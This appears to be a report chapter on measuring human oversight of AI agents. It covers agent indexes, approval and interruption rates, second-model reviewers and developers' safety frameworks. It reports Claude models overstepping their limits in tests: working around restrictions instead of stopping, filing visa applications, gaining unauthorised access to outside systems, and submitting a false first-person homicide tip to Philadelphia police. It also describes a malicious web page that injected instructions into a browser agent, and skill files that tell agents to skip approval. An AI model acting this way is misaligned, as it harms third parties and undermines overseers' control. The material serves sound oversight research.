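*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest application of the five user roles so far. It documents 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Agents had to reach at least level 2 to be included, which the researchers treated as equivalent to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3. Most products covered a range of levels.

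| Type of agent | Number | Usual levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Business platforms, while a customer designs an agent | 13 | 1 to 2 |
| The same platforms, once the agent is running | 13 | 3 to 5 |

ChatGPT Agent ranged from level 2 to level 4 and needed the user's approval for sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. Claude Code ranged from level 1 to level 4, depending on its mode. Perplexity's Comet browser was at level 4 to 5 because it carried out requests without approval and gave the user little chance to steer it. On business platforms, the user's role differs most between building an agent and running it. A customer who builds an agent in HubSpot's Breeze makes most of the choices during the design, but the finished agent is at level 5 because it can start whenever a database changes, with nobody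 involved.

Comet and Breeze have the same top level but carry different risks. Breeze works mainly inside a company's own databases, which limits the harm it can do to outsiders. Comet reads web pages that anyone can write, and security researchers found that a malicious page could give Comet instructions as if they came from the user. Staufer and colleagues found reports of such weaknesses in two of the five browser agents. These reports are too few to show that higher levels cause more incidents.

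The researchers based the ratings on public documents, websites and demonstrations, and ran no experiments on how the agents behaved. The levels therefore describe oversight as presented in those sources, which may differ from oversight in practice. Every company had four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies offered substantive comments.

The agents' documented controls varied. Ten of the 30 agents gave users a detailed record of their actions and visible reasoning, while six showed only a summary of the reasoning. Five had a "watch mode" for following critical actions live. Twenty documented a way to pause or stop the agent, but four had no documented stop option despite running on their own: Alibaba's MobileAgent, IBM's watsonx, n8n and HubSpot's Breeze. Feng and colleagues treat an emergency off switch as essential at level 5, where it is the only control the user, as an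 observer, is supposed to have. If HubSpot's documentation is complete, a customer whose Breeze agent is running at that level doesn't have this switch.

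## Measuring oversight of agents from their code and from their use

The AI Agent Index rated oversight based on what companies publish about their products. Researchers can also assess oversight themselves by reading the code that runs an agent or studying records of how people use it.

### Scoring an agent's code

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score an agent from its orchestration code, the software that passes messages between the language model, its tools and the user. Scoring the agent without running it saves money and prevents it from doing damage during the assessment. They rate the agent's impact, meaning the consequences of what it can do, separately from the oversight that developers and users have over it. As a trial, three researchers scored ten applications that use AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents. The number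 in brackets is how many applications they placed at each level.

| Attribute | Least autonomous | Middle | Most autonomous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impact: actions | Conversation only (0) | Preset tools (2) | Can run any code (8) |
| Impact: environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power (1) | A container that shields the host machine (2) | The internet and the host machine (7) |
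| Oversight: orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order (2) | Flexible order, limited number of exchanges (5) | No limit (3) |
| Oversight: human in the loop | Always consults the user (2) | Consults the user about when to stop (1) | Never consults the user (7) |
| Oversight: observability | Dashboards or explanations for users (5) | Logs (5) | No logs (0) |

Most scores come from a few settings. To score the human in the loop, the researchers checked the "human_input_mode" setting. When it is "always", the agent asks for human input after every step, and when it is "never", the agent doesn't wait for any. "Terminate", or a mixture of settings across several agents, gets the middle score.

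The three raters agreed fairly well overall, with a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed least about actions (0.30), because developers can add their own tools, which don't appear in AutoGen's settings. Observability was also hard to rate (0.47), since a log that helps a developer find bugs may be meaningless to the user.

Even a simple setting can be hard to score. Cihon and colleagues describe two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRag_Ollama, as having one subagent that consults a person while the others work without one. By their own rule, both should score in the middle, but for the human in the loop they gave GraphRag_Ollama the least autonomous score and Dream Team the most autonomous.

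Application developers mostly kept AutoGen's oversight defaults, so the people who write a framework decide a good deal about the products built with it. One exception was Composio, which consistently overrode the default of running an agent's code in a protective container.

### What the code leaves out

The "always" setting doesn't guarantee that a person answers. If the developer has also given the agent an automatic reply, it may wait and then carry on. An inspector can find that reply in the code but can't tell whether anyone reads or understands the requests. Cihon and colleagues exclude users' competence from their method. They also leave open whether an agent that needs approval for every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several ways to find information. The answer probably depends on which actions the agent takes before the approval.

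Some of an agent's instructions are in neither the orchestration code nor the model. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, examined "skills", files of written instructions that an agent loads when a task requires them. Some skills include instructions to proceed without asking the user. If a check exists only because of another written instruction, a skill like this can remove the check without any change to the code.

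Of 1.53 million English-language skills in public repositories, 5.8% contained an instruction that loosened oversight, and 16.9% contained one that tightened it. About 70% of the loosening instructions applied unconditionally. The skill counts come from a trained detector that found 61% of the loosening instructions in a test set, so 5.8% is more likely too low than too high. The counts don't show how often agents loaded or obeyed these skills. But an inspector who reads only the orchestration code could record an approval step that a text file tells the agent to skip.

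### What Anthropic recorded

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of agents at work from late 2025 and early 2026. One source is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public programming interface. Anthropic sees each of these calls in isolation and can't reliably join them into sessions. The other source is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a whole session.

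For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff could not read the customers' records, so they had Claude read each tool call in context and judge whether a person was involved. By this measure, 73% of the calls had a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, a record may contain a person's words only because the agent is moderating that person's message. The 73% is therefore an upper bound, and it includes both people who approved the call and people who only set the task an hour earlier.

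In Claude Code, the researchers could measure behaviour more directly. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

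The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that people were also letting existing models run for longer. Duration is an imperfect measure of autonomy, though, because a faster model does the same unsupervised work in less time.

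### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

A new user who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and has little reason to interrupt. Someone who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approval to active monitoring, which could be an improvement. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, and the two harmful ones involve a customer database. A user who clicks through 100 prompts may miss both, while one who ignores the routine steps and watches the database may stop both. The second user's agent would count as more autonomous under a definition based only on approvals, though that user supervises it better.

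The published rates don't establish that this happens. They are averages over all sessions at each level of experience, so the extra interruptions may come from sessions in which users still approve actions by hand. If so, it's possible that nobody is watching the automatically approved actions. People also interrupt for many reasons. The most common reason was to supply missing context or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 in late 2025 while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A falling rate can mean that the agent needs less correction or that people have stopped checking what it does.

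The rise is also modest in absolute terms. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that experienced users don't intervene much more often. If a session has four turns and each turn is independent, the chance of at least one interruption rises from 1 − 0.95⁴, about 19%, to 1 − 0.91⁴, about 31%. More than two thirds of an experienced user's sessions would still have no interruptions.

Independent evidence gives less support to the idea that people make up for fewer approvals. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% said they watched the output and stepped in when needed. But developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they didn't use more safeguards. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least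 one type of action without looking closely. Code review doesn't catch actions that leave no trace in the code, such as opening a file of passwords. Only 20% of the developers surveyed logged or audited what their agents did. The results are self-reported, from a sample recruited partly through social media.

The survey also shows why inspecting a product can't determine how much oversight it gets. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the autonomy they reported granting, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained 2.1%. Wu and colleagues first asked about autonomy using the five user roles, but switched to a simple five-point scale because people in the pilot found the options hard to interpret.

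### A company studying its own product

No outsider could have followed Claude Code sessions from start to finish as Anthropic did. Its figures are good evidence of which buttons its customers press, but much weaker evidence of how carefully they watch. The figures cover only one company's models, and Claude Code's users overwhelmingly write software, which is unusually easy to test before release. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its recommendation that regulators not require people to approve every action. The recommendation may still be right, but evidence for it from other companies' users would be more convincing.

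The least supervised work is also the hardest to observe. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. The analysis excluded non-interactive use, a substantial share of activity in which a program may start the agent with nobody at the keyboard.

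The company also chooses the default settings, which affect what it measures. During the February study, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so part of the trend may only reflect people changing that setting. Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, so a repeat of the study would probably find new users approving far fewer actions in their first session, whether or not they trusted the agent more.

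### What acceptance rates show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click by reflex. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they evidently will refuse when there is something to read and think about. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the acceptance rate for permission prompts at 93%.

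The acceptance rate alone can't separate effective approval from nominal approval. If people never refuse a harmless request,

acceptance rate = 1 − (share of requests that are harmful × share of those that people catch)

Users would approve 97% of requests if 3% were harmful and they caught them all, or if 20% were harmful and they caught 15% of those. The increase from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful or that the agent made fewer objectionable requests.

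To get a better measure, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. For most of them, then, approval was nominal, as research on human approvers in other fields would suggest. The testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs, so people working on their own code may do better.

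People did better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones. There were only 18 prompts, all in plain language, which may explain part of the difference from the coding study. Many of the overreaching actions were also milder, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, and some people may have wanted them.

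Another group in the experiment set standing rules and saw fewer prompts, averaging 10.9. They blocked only about 40% of the seven actions, mostly because they chose "ask me" as the rule and then said yes when asked. Yet people reported a strong sense of control under every arrangement, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the difference. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. A product that treats it as a lasting preference could give an agent permanent permission for actions the user approved only because they were tired.

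### When a second model approves

Anthropic describes Claude Code's auto mode as delegating approvals to a second model, and calls that model a substitute for a human approver. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature, which OpenAI describes in its documentation, *Auto-review*, as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

That description is accurate about the agent's permissions. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and asks for approval when it needs to go outside. Auto-review doesn't enlarge the sandbox, but it does change how much happens without a person's consent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720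 would have waited for a person's decision. The reviewing model approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asked the user.

The users therefore gave up approval for all but three of the 720 requests. The reviewing model's acceptance rate was 99%, higher than that of Claude Code's human users, which is another reason not to treat a high rate as proof of carelessness.

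"Delegated" fits best when a user chooses the reviewer, sets its rules and can take the decision back. Codex users can write their own review policy and ask to retry a refused action. But the reviewing model also reviews that request, and it can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. A delegate usually can't overrule the person who appointed it. The word also fits poorly when someone uses auto mode only because it was on by default.

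"Replaced" is more accurate, because a classifier still examines the request before the action happens, and it may do so better than the person did. In Anthropic's test, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In the earlier article, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and Anthropic says someone who reviews actions carefully might be worse off relying on it instead.

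An accurate classification would therefore record that an automated check has replaced human approval. An assessor can count that check as oversight or as part of the agent. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action 1% of the time and a second model stops 89% of those attempts. If the assessor counts the second model as an overseer, the agent has a 1% error rate and 89% of its errors are caught. If the assessor counts it as part of the agent, the agent has a 0.11% error rate and nothing checks it. The expected harm is the same, but under an oversight-based definition the agent looks supervised in the first case and fully autonomous in the second.

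Some arrangements keep human approval for the actions that matter most. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model could allow an action or refer it to the user, but could not refuse it. It referred ten of the 18 actions, including all seven that exceeded the request. Human approval then covered fewer actions, but it was still far from fully effective, since people approved those seven actions 46% of the time.

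### Measurements that can improve while the risk stays the same

If a regulator or customer rewarded good scores on these measurements, a developer could raise most of them cheaply.

| Measurement | How to improve it without lowering the risk |
| --- | --- |
| Human-input setting in the code | Choose "always" and add an automatic reply |
| Observability score | Build a dashboard that nobody opens |
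| Share of actions that a person approves | Ask about harmless actions too |
| Share of prompts that users refuse | Add requests that users will obviously turn down |
| Interruption rate, as a sign of monitoring | Release an agent that gets stuck more often |
| Length of unaided runs | Have the agent stop to ask needless questions |
| Share of actions that are irreversible | Split harmless work into more steps |

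Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible. If an agent reads 24 files, using one call for each, and then emails a customer, 4% of its calls are irreversible. If its developer makes it read the same files in 99 smaller pieces, the rate falls to 1%, although the agent still sends the same email.

The share of planted harmful actions that a check stops is harder to inflate, because the check has to work to score well. A developer who writes the test can still inflate it by planting only obviously harmful actions, or by testing the approver at the start of a session, before fatigue sets in. An outside tester could choose the actions and spread them through ordinary work. As with the invoice agents, an assessor would still need to know how often the agent attempts something harmful.

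## Claude's unintended actions on live websites: oversight by later review

When an AI developer runs automated tests of an agent, often nobody controls, monitors or approves its actions as it works. People can then check what it did only by reviewing the log afterward. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude models took actions on real websites that nobody at the company had intended, and in one case Anthropic took ten weeks to notice.

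Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes cases of unintended actions by Claude in tests and in employees' use. Some involved websites run by federal, state and local government agencies. In most cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In others, it submitted forms that it should not have submitted.

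### The Philadelphia police tip

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Anthropic told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive". The instructions did not forbid submitting forms.

At 11:27 pm on July 18, Claude submitted a form about a real unsolved killing on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the case's page, although the page described no suspect. It left the name and contact fields blank.

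Anthropic had begun reviewing old test transcripts that month. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) explains that it started with cybersecurity tests and left those it considered lower-risk until last. Anthropic found the tip on September 28, after 72 days, and stopped the test the same day. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the company told the police nine days later, on October 7. In its own report, Anthropic gives the date as October 8 and says it shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete.

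Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip. Officers then found it in their tip records and the notification email in a spam folder. Nobody had read the tip, and it had never reached the centre that vets tips for detectives. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". It said that an AI system posing as a person with knowledge of a homicide was no less serious because of the department's own safeguards, and that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators".

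The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about it. The nine days Anthropic then took to report it are harder to excuse, though OpenAI, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine after an incident of its own, said that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting this kind of misbehaviour.

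The police received a first-person account from Claude of a sighting that never happened, though Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible, since the task called for examples and Claude had nothing to gain from a false tip.

### What Anthropic was checking

Anthropic described its usual checks in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, four weeks before the company found the tip. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for the rest it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Software therefore did most of the later review, and a person would look only at what it flagged.

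That summer Anthropic also added a classifier that blocks an action, ends the task and alerts a person if a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. Anthropic added it in response to more serious incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. The classifier would have been little help with the police form, because that test was meant to use the internet.

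When an unintended action is discovered late, it can be repeated before anyone intervenes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude filed 20 visa applications through the State Department's website during tests, one in May and 19 in August. If somebody had noticed the May application and changed the test, the other 19 might not have been filed.

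### How harm builds up before discovery

The number of harmful actions an agent takes before anyone finds out depends on how much of the log people review and how late they review it. On average,

harmful actions before discovery = (1 ÷ share reviewed) + (harmful actions per day × delay in days)

If reviewers read a tenth of the log, it takes ten harmful actions on average for one to appear in their sample. The agent then continues to act while that action waits for review. The table uses an invented agent that takes two harmful actions a day, and assumes that reviewers recognise any harmful action they read and stop the agent at once.

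| Share of actions reviewed | Delay before review | Harmful actions before discovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1 day | 3 |
| 10% | 1 day | 12 |
| All | 7 days | 15 |
| All | 72 days | 145 |
| 10% | 72 days | 154 |

This agent's operator gains much more from reviewing actions sooner than from reviewing a larger share of them. For rare harms, a larger share helps more, because if the agent did something harmful once a year, a 10% sample would take ten years on average to include a case, however promptly someone reviewed it.

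A small sample of runs is enough to catch misbehaviour when it is common. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. A reviewer who read five of the 43 runs at random would have had a 71% chance of finding at least one of the nine. If such behaviour occurred in one run in a thousand, the chance would be about 0.5%.

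Reviewers can also fail to recognise a problem when they see it. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. If reviewers check a 10% sample of actions and recognise only half the harmful ones in it, they catch about 5% of all harmful actions.

### Whether anyone can undo the action

Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right for the tip, but Novaknown points out that this was because a spam filter in Philadelphia stopped it. Anthropic's audit came far too late to make a difference. Had detectives read the tip in July, they might have spent days on it or questioned somebody who lived on that street, and no correction in October could have undone that. The visa applications were incomplete, and the government had not processed any of them.

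How much a delay in review matters depends on how long the action stays reversible. A review a week later is early enough if a submitted form waits a month in a queue, but too late if somebody acts on it within the hour. Reviewers can't tell from the agent's log which of these will happen. Anthropic's earlier estimate that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible came from reading the calls themselves, but the same click on "submit" can be harmless or permanent depending on what the recipient does next.

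### Finding the right logs

An audit also fails if it omits the relevant transcripts. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling files for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident that had been logged about seven months earlier, in January.

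Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no other case as severe as the four Anthropic already knew about. The discovery of the police tip later in September is consistent with that result, because Anthropic considers the tip much less severe. But a reassuring result, even from a very large search, covers only the kind of harm the searchers had in mind.

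The police could not have done this audit themselves, because the tip's name and contact fields were blank and only Anthropic's log connected it to Claude. Anthropic could see what Claude had sent, but it needed the police to establish what happened to the tip afterward.

Later review depends on an accurate log. Anthropic reports that in the four cybersecurity incidents Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. If an agent could edit its own records and had a reason to, reviewers would find little evidence of what it had done.

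### How the definitions would classify the test

The Philadelphia test would count as autonomous under most oversight-based definitions, if their wording were applied to software on the web. Nobody was controlling or monitoring the model, which is the criterion in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. No operator had chosen the form, whereas the Pentagon requires an operator to choose a semi-autonomous weapon's target. On the scale of user roles, the model was at or near level 5. These classifications are accurate about the lack of oversight, but they would be the same if an employee had read the log the next morning and phoned the police.

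Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels partly account for audit. The test fits level 8 best, because the transcript was available to anyone who looked. But level 8 does not distinguish between an operator who looks after an hour and one who looks after 72 days.

A capability-based definition works no better here. It would rank Haiku, Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, well below Mythos 5, but inventing a witness and pressing a button takes very little skill.

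A definition could give credit for audit, but it would have to specify how much review counts and how soon it must happen. Otherwise a developer could get credit for nominal oversight, such as storing logs that nobody reads. A workable condition might be that somebody reviews a stated share of actions before they become irreversible. No audit could meet that condition for actions that are irreversible immediately, so the developer would need prior approval or some automatic block.

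Anthropic has in effect moved in that direction. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built tools that blocked all the disclosed cases in trials, though this was an easy test because the designers already knew about those cases.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Anthropic found the tip, judged how serious it was and decided what to publish. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, called the voluntary disclosure encouraging but said it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification". Transluce does that kind of work and so has an interest in recommending it, but that doesn't make the point less valid.

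Six days after the disclosure, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. By contrast, when METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, its non-public evidence consisted of documents the company supplied, written answers and interviews. An assessor with an employee's access can also look for evidence the company didn't think to supply.

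Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require some redactions. METR's first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how far AI speeds up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but have to rely on METR's account of it.

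In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026): METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a good deal if an assessor finds that an agent is still doing something harmful.

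*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argued before the October announcement that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's published criteria for independence rule out holding equity in the company, but that rule doesn't address friendships. Anthropic compares the arrangement to supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

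The objection about size is also fair, since six people reading one transcript a minute would need more than 600 working years to read 481 million. Outside assessors will have to rely on automated searches, as Anthropic did, and if they use Anthropic's filters, they may miss the same things. Even so, METR's involvement has already helped, because the fourth cybersecurity incident came to light while Anthropic was gathering files for METR.

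A developer's own review can be more useful than an outsider's for preventing harm. Anthropic's staff have every transcript and could stop the test on the day they found the tip, whereas METR can only publish. But a developer that benefits from a lower autonomy rating shouldn't be the only source of evidence on how well it checks itself. The New York employers that withheld their bias audits show the risk of relying on self-reporting. A definition could reasonably count a developer's own audit only if an outsider can sample the logs, measure how much the developer reviewed and how late, and publish both numbers. Neither number would help a competitor build a better model, so a company would have little excuse to redact them.

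## Developers' safety frameworks: autonomy as what a model can do

The safety frameworks in which AI companies plan for catastrophic harm mostly start from what a model can do, rather than how closely people oversee it. A developer can change that oversight without changing the model, for example by tightening its reviews of an agent's log or letting them lapse. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with a safety framework. All twelve use capability thresholds, which are levels at which specific abilities would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards.

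### What crosses a threshold, and what happens then

The table covers the thresholds closest to autonomy in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Threshold | What the AI can do | What the developer then does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI | Act on its own and deceive people well enough to commit serious sabotage, given heavy reliance on it and wide access | Reports on the models' abilities, the monitoring and the level of risk |
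| Anthropic, automated research | Replace all the company's researchers at up to five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Logs all critical AI development, tests alignment, starts ambitious security projects, publishes the findings |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | Help every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Holds back deployment until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
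| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or cut the time for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 | Also applies safeguards during development |
| Google DeepMind, automated research (2025 wording) | Do all the work of any Google team that is trying to improve AI, at about the same cost | Reviews the safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

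None of these thresholds for automated research depends on whether a person approves the model's actions. A model that could replace Anthropic's research staff would meet the company's threshold even if Anthropic kept every researcher and had them check each result.

Anthropic's policy has two more thresholds, for chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. In the policy's example of doubled progress, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so models improve by a factor of nine. A year at double speed would bring two normal years of progress, or a factor of 81 (9 × 9). Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, since a company could speed up by hiring more people or buying more chips.

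Anthropic's policy used to set stricter consequences for crossing a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay its models as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

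OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and self-improvement. It lists "long-range autonomy" among areas that need more research and doesn't give autonomy its own threshold, but it does treat autonomy as part of the abilities it sets thresholds for. For example, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems "without human intervention". The phrase describes what the model could do without help, even if people are watching it.

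Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities, because such models can be dangerous before customers have them. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, added "Tracked Capability Levels" to the existing "Critical" ones. It also merged the domains of misalignment and machine-learning research, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The analysis welcomes the new levels but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment.

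### A threshold met by forecast

In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the announcement to an amended prospectus that the company filed on November 10 for its stock-market listing. Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

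The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. Benchmarks show a faster trend only after the company has done the research that caused it, and Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. Counting forecasts allows earlier precautions, but forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted forecasts about future models from the assessment METR published that month.

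Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of that report, which amounts to about 11 days less progress in a year than the policy's doubling requires. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. AP (2026) summarised METR's findings as Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but the policy compares against progress without significant help from AI, which is harder to establish.

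The forecast also affects what the threshold triggers. Anthropic must get an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research. A determination about future models doesn't clearly make any current model highly capable, so Anthropic could have met its threshold without yet having to get that review.

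### How METR measures a time horizon

A threshold such as "can replace the research staff" is hard to test directly, so evaluators look for measurable abilities that come before it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known measure, METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

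METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of them as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks, METR has to use an expert's estimate instead.

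The AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success to the length of the task. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is one half whatever the value of *b*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The table uses that figure and, for simplicity, sets *b* to 1, though METR fits a separate value for each agent.

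| Time a person needs | GPT-5's chance of success on the simplified curve |
| --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 90% |
| 34 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 22% |
| 40 hours | 5% |

An employer who needed four successes in five could give this agent only tasks that take people about half an hour. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks doesn't mean a 50% chance on each one.

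METR says that the time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work unsupervised. METR adds that agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. Solving 1,000 one-hour problems in a row does not give a model a 1,000-hour horizon, because many people could split that work between them.

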